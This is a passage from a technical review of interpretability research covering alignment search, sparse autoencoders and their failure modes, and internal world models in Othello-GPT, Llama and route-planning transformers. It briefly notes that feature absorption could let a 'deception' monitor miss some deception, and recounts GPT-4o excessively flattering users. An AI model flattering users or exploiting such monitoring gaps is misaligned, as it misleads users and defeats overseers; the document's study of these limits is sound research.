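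The reply answers the middle test but not the last row of the table. Replacing the whole hidden activation of the small network gives 5, as it should, whereas replacing the whole activation in GPT-2's feed-forward network has no such effect. It is still disputed whether a pathway that carries the concept only during an intervention counts as part of the model's own mechanism. It does if the question is what the network could be made to do, but not if the question is whether a concept lies behind the model's ordinary answers. To answer the second question, the effect of a direction found by search should also have to appear when the entire component is patched.

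### Maps that fit any algorithm

Alignment search uses a rotation, so it assumes that concepts lie along straight directions or in flat subspaces. A more flexible map could handle curved concepts, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that using one can make the method meaningless. They proved that, with no limit on the map, any network that performs a task matches *any* algorithm for that task. The proof needs a few further assumptions, chiefly that different inputs never produce the same activation and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer.

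These two conditions are enough to allow a misleading result. If every input has its own activation, a flexible map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and after the swap returns an activation that leads to the desired answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, while the network supplies only distinguishable inputs and a way to produce outputs.

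Their experiments went further than the theorem. They tested the hypothesis about repeated names on untrained Pythia language models with random weights. With a flexible map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. The map also worked well on small Pythia models that never learn this task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, a variable had seemed easy to find with rotations in early layers and hard to find in the third. With flexible maps, that difference disappeared.

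Sutter and colleagues found one sign of a problem in the map itself, which failed on test sentences with names absent from its training sentences. Held-out sentences with familiar names had not revealed this failure. Testing on new names does not catch every problem, though. Makelov and colleagues tested their misleading direction on new names, places and sentence patterns, and it still had its effect.

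Accuracy rises as the map becomes more flexible, and the data don't show how flexible it should be. If we allow only straight directions, a circle of weekdays may look like a poor representation of the week, but if we allow any map at all, we can find every concept we look for, even in an untrained network. Researchers had the same argument about the size of probes and never settled it.

Researchers have to choose an assumption about how models store information before they measure anything, and each finding depends on that choice. One reason to prefer linear maps is that a layer begins by multiplying its input by matrices, so it can easily use a concept that lies along a direction. Another is that in the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were near-perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this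 suggestive but admit they can't turn the intuition into an argument, and linear maps sometimes outperformed the model itself. Layers also contain non-linear steps, so a model could use information that no linear map would find. At a minimum, a map should do much better on a trained model than on an untrained copy, and it should work on cases unlike those used to fit it.

A researcher can doubt current measurements and still think interpretability is worth pursuing. Christopher Potts, who helped develop alignment search, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that neural networks are closed systems that we built and should be easier to understand than living ones. But if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour for now, and invest in interpretability for when those tests fall short. He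 notes that when OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people discovered the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals contributed to the fix.

### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions that experiments can address.

- Are the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary the model's own? If models have clear concepts, separately trained dictionaries should agree on them, and the model should depend on them. A sceptic suspects that much of the order comes from the method, and would want to see the same method applied to a random network.
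- Is a model's internal map of a domain correct? Where the facts are known, as on a game board or a globe, clear concepts should give a map that also holds for unusual cases. Disorganised ones could give a patchwork that is accurate where training data were plentiful.
- Does a representation survive a change of context? One concept with one representation should keep its direction, or its shape, across wordings, languages and long conversations. A fractured concept needs a new probe for each. The sceptic adds that a failed transfer may be the probe's fault, and truth probes are the most contested case.
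- Does the answer use the representation? This is the question of $h_1$ and $h_3$, and it decides whether correcting a representation would correct the answer.
- Can anyone predict the failures? If superposition is the main source of trouble, the overlaps between features should indicate which inputs go wrong. If models have several partial versions of a concept, the failures should cluster where one version gives way to another. A successful prediction on new inputs would also be the best reply to the sceptic, since a tool that merely fitted old data would have no reason to get it right.
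- Can internal states be put into words? Clear concepts should be translatable, at least where people have them too. A fluent description could also be the translator's own guess from the text, which is the problem of the probe that learns the task by itself, in a form that is much easier to believe.

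## Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own concepts

A probe can find only concepts a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. If a model stores many clear features in superposition, the directions in the dictionary should be those features.

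### How the method works

An encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $f$ usually turns negative values into zero, so most entries stay inactive. A decoder then adds up the directions $d_j$ of the active entries, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

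Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\Big[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\Big]$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active entries, weighted by $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the network could use thousands of entries for each activation, and none would need to mean anything. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a hard limit. TopK, for example, keeps only the $k$ strongest entries.

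Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. That is too many entries to name by hand, so they showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which an entry was most active and asked for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 passages, 50 that activated the entry and 50 random ones that didn't, and predicted which ones activated it. The entry's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.5.

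This test is easy to pass because the passages are random. If an entry labeled "mammals" does not activate on text about whales, hardly any of the 50 passages on which it is inactive will mention a whale, so the gap barely lowers the score.

The early results were exciting nonetheless. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a small transformer. According to Korznikov and colleagues, this and parallel work by Huben and colleagues found interpretable features, such as ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a frontier model. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind writes in the 2024 essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that Anthropic's largest dictionary had 34 million entries, and that its researchers speculated there might be orders of magnitude more features to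 find.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that a dictionary's entries depend on its size. A small dictionary may have one entry for mathematics, while a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured this splitting with a concept that has a perfect answer key, the first letter of a word. In one dictionary of about 16,000 entries for Gemma-2-2B, they found an entry for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They trained a probe on the single best entry for each letter, then on the best two, and compared the F1 scores. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true cases it catches:

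$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The second entry raised the score markedly for "L" but added almost nothing for "N", so "N" had not split. Chanin and colleagues don't regard splitting as much of a problem, since both halves are easy to identify. But the two entries for "L" may only reflect the dictionary's size, so they could mislead someone into inferring that the model's concept is fractured.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily match the model's features more closely, either. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with nine entries could store every combination, such as "red circle", and would then need only one active entry per object instead of two. The sparsity penalty favours this, although the model has only six features. With enough entries, a dictionary could hold one for every activation in its training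 data, as Gao of OpenAI has pointed out, and it would then explain nothing.

### Absorption

Absorption is a worse fault, because the entry still looks right. Suppose a model represents starting with "S" as a direction $s$ and the word "short" as a perpendicular direction $t$, both of length 1. The activation for "snake" contains $s$, and the activation for "short" contains $s+t$, because "short" also starts with "S". The two dictionaries below both rebuild these activations perfectly, using only directions of length 1.

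| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Strengths for "snake" | Strengths for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $s$ | $t$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing | $s$ | $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favors the second dictionary because its penalty is lower. Its first entry is active on "snake", "sun" and "seven", so anyone who inspects it will label it "starts with S", but it is not active on "short". The entry for "short" now includes the information that the word starts with S. The same could happen with any pair of concepts in which one implies the other. In a dictionary with entries for "mammal" and "whale", turning off the first whenever the second is active would lower the penalty, even if the model's own concept of a mammal is flawless.

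Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption in an artificial setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption affected that pair but not the other two.

They then found the same effect in Gemma-2-2B. One entry at layer 3 picked out words that start with "S" with an F1 of 0.81, but it was not active on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe for "starts with S" classified it correctly. An entry for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first entry's cosine, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

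To check that the model used this part, they set the "short" entry to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. No other entry had nearly as large an effect. When they removed the probe's direction from the entry and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model represented and used the fact that "short" starts with "S", but the dictionary encoded that fact in the entry for "short" rather than in an entry for the first letter.

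Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Larger dictionaries and those with fewer active entries had more of it. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only words on which the main entries are completely inactive and a single other entry dominates. Absorption is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model for deception, because an entry labelled "deception" might fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own, more specific entry.

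### Dictionaries that disagree

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, though their dictionaries should agree if they contain the model's own units. Leask and colleagues concluded that year that the method does not find canonical units of analysis, meaning one set of basic units that everyone would arrive at. A single dictionary entry may also combine simpler ones. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split the entry for "Einstein" into pieces such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

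Two dictionaries can perform equally well and still contain different features, according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). This difference alone doesn't prove that the entries are arbitrary. If a model has a million features and each dictionary has room for a tenth of them, each could contain a different set of real features.

Korznikov and colleagues removed this ambiguity by using features they had made up. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. Each dictionary had 3,200 entries, enough for one per feature. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, a popular type, had an entry close to the true direction (a cosine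 above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In real text, some concepts are far more common than others. When the artificial features were similarly uneven in frequency, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

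This test may be harder than the real task. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 19 other active features disturb a reading by about 0.1 × √19, or 0.44. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 159 other active features would disturb it by only about 0.26. But TopK succeeded when features were equally frequent, so that version was solvable, and the other types failed without any warning sign. The bias towards common features also matters in practice, because dictionaries are most likely to leave out rare concepts, which are the ones one would most want to check.

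### Random networks

A method for finding learned concepts should find fewer of them in an untrained network than in a trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. It also includes a control in which each occurrence of a word, such as "whale", gets a new random embedding.

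They had a language model describe 100 entries from each dictionary and then test the descriptions, and scored the results by AUC. For the largest Pythia, the scores of the trained model and the random copies overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. But for the smallest, the random copies scored lower than the trained model. This fits an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

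Random weights leave more structure intact than one might expect. If an activation is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_j a_j d_j = \sum_j a_j\,(W d_j)$$

The directions change, but the strengths $a_j$ don't, and only a few of them are above zero. A random network therefore still has something like a "whale" direction, which comes from the text rather than from training. An entry that matches this direction gets the description "the word whale" and a high score.

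Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random copies, the entropy of each entry's activity across tokens. This is 0 bits for an entry that is active only on "whale" and 3 bits for one that is equally active on eight animal names. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random copies, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. This is evidence that models learn concepts more general than single words, and that autoencoders pick up some of them. But high entropy isn't enough to identify a learned concept, since the control with random embeddings had it too. An entry that is active on many different words and has a description that predicts its activity is much better evidence of a learned concept than a high score alone.

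### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model, and compared fully trained dictionaries with three restricted versions. In the first, the directions were random and never changed. In the second, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights were random, so chance determined which passages activated each entry most.

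The table gives their results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. "Reading a concept" measures how accurately text can be classified, for example by sentiment or topic, using only the single best entry. For "Editing a fact", the researchers swap entries between "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there, and the score averages performance on these two requirements.

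| Dictionary | Variation reproduced | Reading a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted versions match the trained one holds only if one picks the best restricted version for each test. With three runs per version, and with other layers and a second model included, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on reading and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing scores also make the differences look smaller than they are, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. It would leave Paris in France and its people speaking French, which meets one requirement and fails the other. Random directions therefore do hardly better than no edit.

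The version with directions close to random edits as well as the trained one, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of length 0.6 that can point anywhere, including along a feature the model uses. For comparison, the main entry for "S" in Chanin and colleagues' study had a cosine of only about 0.6 with the probe. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a free component of about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68. So an entry can be useful even if it points mostly in a meaningless direction, and successful edits don't show that its direction is one of the model's own.

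Interpretability scores were even less informative. Dictionaries with directions close to random averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for trained ones. A random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its entries scoring above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders, and suggest that new types of autoencoder should have to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

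### Comparisons with simpler tools, and a defence

It may not matter whether the entries are the model's own concepts, as long as they are useful. If they were the right units, a classifier built from a few of them should outperform an ordinary probe, especially on unfamiliar data, because it would have fewer ways to fit accidental patterns.

Most comparisons published in 2025, however, were unfavourable to sparse autoencoders. In March, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical tasks and announced that they were giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The AxBench benchmark found that even simple baselines steered models better. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built from dictionary entries, and Korznikov and colleagues cite their study as evidence that autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks. In line with these results, none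 of the dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested on Gemma matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. The probe was trained on labels for that exact task, so the comparison is fair for choosing a tool when labels are available, but not for testing whether the dictionary contains the concept.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* that the dictionaries were the wrong size. They define a model's basic units, which they call atoms, as nearly perpendicular directions, a few of which can be combined to rebuild any activation. The standard dictionary features they examined reproduced only 48.8% of the variation, and 68.2% of them met a stability criterion. With dictionaries large enough for the amount of data, both figures exceeded 99% in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. They also prove that a common type of autoencoder can identify atoms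 if they exist.

Near-perfect reconstruction addresses the complaint that dictionaries lose much of the activation, but not the complaint that they disagree. "Stable" here means that one can tell the atoms in a dictionary apart, and a second dictionary might still contain different ones. Matching the dictionary to the data also brings back Gao's warning, since a dictionary that grows with its data has more room to store particular cases. And because training leaves the angles between directions undetermined, Hu and colleagues measure them with a formula computed from the dictionary itself, so the near-perpendicularity is partly a result of the formula.

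### The strong feature hypothesis

The search for a complete dictionary of features rests on an assumption that few people defended openly. Smith distinguishes the weak claim that models represent some or many features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all features that way. He adds the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together, the strong claim and this assumption form the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a large enough dictionary would completely describe the model. One proposal for AI safety was to build this dictionary and check that every entry is harmless.

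Smith thinks the weak claim has good support and the strong one doesn't. He gives several reasons, which are largely independent of one another.

- There may be no correct list of simple concepts. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and nothing says which of them the model ought to store as a unit.
- Some variables have a job inside a computation but no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter is for by reading the passages on which it is active.
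- A feature's meaning may depend on which part of the model is using it. In small Pythia models, Smith found entries that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical task, though the passages that activated them most suggested something narrower.
- A model can know something without storing it anywhere in particular. A chess player could follow the rule for knights through a collection of habits, none of which states the rule. Smith takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

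The last point is the most important for safety, because a model could pursue a goal with no entry in any dictionary. Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, which may choose a move because a long search favoured it, in which case the reason exists only in the search as a whole. But that search is a separate procedure that calls a neural network, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible but doesn't establish how much of it language models have.

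A commenter asked whether any experiment could distinguish between the strong claim being false and its being true but with features people can't understand. Smith replied that one could look for a structure that clearly does something in the model but doesn't work as a direction, such as the circles of weekdays and months. He added that if the strong claim were true, good enough dictionaries should converge on one set of features, and he knew of no sign of this even in toy models. The toy results in the other studies are more mixed. Autoencoders recovered the true features in Chanin and colleagues' experiment when the features occurred independently of one another, and TopK autoencoders did so when the features were equally common, but real concepts are neither independent nor equally common. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have said more confidently that the hypothesis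 was wrong, though he still expects dictionaries to be useful for exploring a model.

This leaves much of the view that models learn clear concepts intact. Neither Park and colleagues' direction for gender nor superposition depends on a dictionary, and Olah's expectation that concepts become crisper with scale could also be true of concepts that no dictionary contains. But even if a model has clear concepts, we can't conclude that a dictionary's entries are the list of them. An entry can be evidence that the model represents something, but a missing entry is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

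### A blurred concept or a bad dictionary

If an entry labelled "mammal" does not activate on "whale", Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" offers a way to find out why. A tester can train a linear probe for mammals on animals other than whales, then check whether it recognises whales. If it does, the tester can find the entry that is active on "whale" and set it to zero, once whole and once after removing the probe's direction from it. The model's answers to questions about whales in each case then help locate the fault.

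| Does the probe recognise whales? | What happens to the model's answers? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | They get worse, but only if the entry still contains the probe's direction | The dictionary is at fault: "whale" has absorbed "mammal" |
| Yes | They don't depend on the probe's direction | The model has the information but may not use it here |
| No | They were wrong from the start | The model's concept probably leaves out whales |
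| No | They were right from the start | The model may store the fact in another form, or answer by another route |

An entry that is active on both mammals and fur coats needs a different test. If a probe can separate unfamiliar mammals from unfamiliar coats, the model represents the distinction and the dictionary has merged the two. The next step is to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers about milk and live birth change while those about warmth stay the same. If all the answers change, the model itself entangles the concepts, at least along that direction.

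Researchers can distinguish splitting from fracture by replacing one dictionary entry with the other. For example, in a prompt that asks for the first letter of "lamp", they can replace the entry for lowercase "l" with the entry for capital "L", scaled to add the same amount along the probe's direction. If the model still answers "L", its later layers treat the two entries alike, and the concept is divided only in the dictionary. If the model fails, it may have two separate versions of the concept.

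These tests all require a concept that someone has already named and labelled, and sparse autoencoders were supposed to make that work unnecessary. Only cruder checks are available for the tens of thousands of entries without a probe. One can train a second autoencoder from a different random start, and a third on a copy of the model with random weights. If an entry in the first dictionary also appears in the second but not in the third, it probably reflects something the model learned, even if its label is wrong.

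## Whether a model's internal map of a domain is correct

The rules of a board game determine what is on every square after any list of moves, so a short program can compute the correct state for millions of games. Street grids and planetary orbits also have known correct answers, which ordinary text rarely has. Where such answers exist, researchers can check a whole system of related concepts, including states that almost never occur in the training data. They often call a model's internal version of such a system a world model.

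### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares such as "E3, D3, C5", and the model learned to predict the next square without seeing the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games,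 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

A probe with one hidden layer could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained copy. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and let the model continue. For an altered board with $N$ legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the model's top $N$ predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average total of these errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. So the later layers use the information that the probe reads to work out legal moves, even for boards unlike any in training.

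Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the result with Li's made-up story about a crow. The crow, outside a window, hears two friends call out their Othello moves and starts calling legal moves itself. On its perch, the friends find seeds arranged like the discs on their board. They move some seeds, and the crow's next call is a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Beckmann and Queloz take the result to mean that Othello-GPT tracks the changing state of a world, although a small and closed one.

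*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the directions found by linear probes, which classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, can also be used to edit the model's representation of the board. Adding one vector at each layer led to an average of 0.10 errors when changing a disc's colour and 0.02 when erasing a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

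High accuracy may mean little if most squares are easy, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probe with a baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The measure is the share of the remaining gap that the probe closes:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The linear probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the gap, so the activations do track the colour changes. In the recheck, the model predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall, but in only 98.67% of those right after a pass, when one player has no legal move and the other plays twice. Errors were therefore about 20 times as common after a pass. A pass changes whose discs count as "mine", but the list of moves contains no token for a pass.

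The model's answer also doesn't always depend on a correct internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the complete board right. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors, which suggests that the model uses both the board and the shortcut.

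The result holds across different networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear representations of the board appear even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and developed very similar features for it.

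### Coordinates and dates in Llama

General language models also appear to contain maps. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), ran the names of places through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They did the same with names that have a date attached, such as the titles of books and films. If each row of $A$ is one activation and each row of $Y$ holds the true latitude and longitude, or the date, the weights of the probe are

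$$W = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit accidents in the list of names. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data to look for curves and surfaces in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and found one for release dates between 1950 and 2020 and one for 17,381 places in the mainland United States.

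These probes don't show that the model uses the coordinates to answer questions about geography. A map that looks accurate can also be wrong in detail. A probe that had only learned to recognise Ohio might put every unfamiliar Ohio town in the middle of the state, and its average error would still look small because each town would be in roughly the right part of the country.

Reno, Nevada, would be a good test because it lies further west than Los Angeles, although most of Nevada lies east of California. One could check whether the probe places Reno west of Los Angeles, then shift Reno's activation eastward along the longitude direction. If the model's answers about time zones, driving distances and which city is further west all changed to match, they would depend on a single map, as Othello-GPT's moves depend on a single internal representation of the board.

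### Same place, same future

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test a model's map using only its outputs. Their method works for any deterministic finite automaton, which is a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s, which implies that two histories lead to the same state if they allow exactly the same continuations, of any length, and to different states if even one continuation differs.

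In a toy example, four streets run end to end from west to east, joining corners 1 to 5. A driver starts at corner 1 and can go east (E) or west (W). Both moves are legal at corners 2, 3 and 4, so the legal next moves don't distinguish these corners. Longer continuations can, because the driver can go east three times from corner 2 but only twice from corner 3. The last column shows an invented model's answers.

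| Route so far | Corner | Legal next moves | Is EEE possible? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | E or W | yes | yes |
| EE | 3 | E or W | no | no |
| EEEW | 3 | E or W | no | yes |

Even if the model gets the next move right in every row, it still misplaces the driver who turned back, treating EEEW as if it led to corner 2.

The first measure, *compression*, checks whether the model treats two routes to the same place alike. A pair of routes scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. EE and EEEW both lead to corner 3, so the same continuations should be possible after each. The model allows EEE after only one of them, so this pair scores 0.

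The second measure, *distinction*, compares routes to different places. Let $A(q)$ be the continuations that are possible from place $q$, and $A_m(s)$ those that the model allows after route $s$. Let $B(q_1,q_2)$ contain the minimal continuations that are possible from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, meaning that they stop at the first move that tells the places apart. The recall of the model is the share of these that it also uses to separate the two routes:

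$$\text{recall} = \frac{\big|B(q_1,q_2)\cap\big(A_m(s_1)\setminus A_m(s_2)\big)\big|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}$$

For corners 2 and 3, the only such continuation of up to three moves is EEE. The model allows it after E but not after EE, so recall for that pair of routes is 1. It allows it after both E and EEEW, so recall there is 0, and the average is 0.5. Precision reverses the question and starts from the continuations by which the *model* separates the routes, written $B_m$:

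$$\text{precision} = \frac{\big|B_m(s_1,s_2)\cap\big(A(q_1)\setminus A(q_2)\big)\big|}{|B_m(s_1,s_2)|}$$

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that allows exactly the right next moves after every possible route must have the right map. But a nearly perfect score on next moves doesn't imply a nearly correct map. In the example, checking next moves would reveal the fault only after a route like EEEWEE, where the driver has reached corner 5 and the model still allows another move east. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme case, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that contains no information about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

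### Driving through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence began with the starting point and destination. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

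All three models nearly always predicted a legal next turn. When asked for whole routes between new pairs of places, the first model found the shortest path in 97% of cases. Linear probes recovered the current intersection from the activations with 91% to 99% accuracy. These models count as having an internal map by the tests that Othello-GPT had passed.

To imitate detours, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. The destination always remained reachable.

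| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

In the first row, a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the routes that had one. The training routes in that row averaged about 40 tokens, and $0.99^{40}$ is about 0.67, so roughly a third of trips should include at least one detour, and nearly a third of trips failed.

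Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the model's routes imply. They kept every real intersection in place and used real streets wherever they could. When a model's directions used a street that doesn't exist, they added a false street, choosing the one that let the route continue longest. The map for the random-walk model contains streets labelled northwest that head east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether isolated errors could explain this, they took correct routes and introduced random wrong directions at the same rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

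The researchers made the drawing from unusual trips, with starting points and destinations picked at random. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes on these trips were invalid, compared with under 5% on trips like those in training, though maps drawn from ordinary trips looked similar. The false streets also may not be stored in the model. A model with a correct map could still produce a turn where there is no street if it lost track of its position, like a driver who loses count of the blocks. The tests can't distinguish this error from an error in the map itself.

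The scores also need careful interpretation. For a model trained on shortest routes, it is reasonable to give a legal turn away from the destination less than 1% probability, but distinction recall counts this as not recognising the turn. That objection doesn't apply to the random-walk model, but its compression score of 0.50 comes from a harsh rule. For each pair of routes, the test samples 30 complete continuations, and one disagreement anywhere fails the pair. If each continuation has 40 turns, a pair has 1,200 chances to fail, so an independent error on one turn in 1,700 would be enough to fail half the pairs. When the test compared only the next turn, the same model scored 100%. It also coped with detours at half of all turns, which would be surprising if its map were useless.

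The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games does very well on these tests. It scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal at every rate of detours. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and only 5% of its games stayed legal with detours at 10% of moves. Random games and random walks visit many unusual states that good players and direct routes mostly avoid. But the championship model also had far fewer games to learn from, about 140,000 including those set aside for testing, so variety may not fully explain the gap.

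### What carries over to a new task

A model might have a correct map but use it only for the task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore train the model further on a few examples of a new task and look at how it generalises. They call this method an inductive bias probe, because many rules can fit a few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of those rules over others.

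On the road with five corners, one would label each corner 0 or 1 at random. If corner 3 gets a 1, the new training data might include the route EE with the label 1. A model that organises routes by corner should then also give EEEW a 1. With $\hat m_D(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$ after training on the small dataset $D$, the two scores are, before rescaling,

$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \text{same state}\big)$$

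$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \text{different states}\big)$$

averaged over 100 random sets of labels. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect.

After the same small amount of training on new tasks, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one never trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning the game didn't help. But when the new task was to predict whether black or white had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%, so some of what it had learned about the board did carry over.

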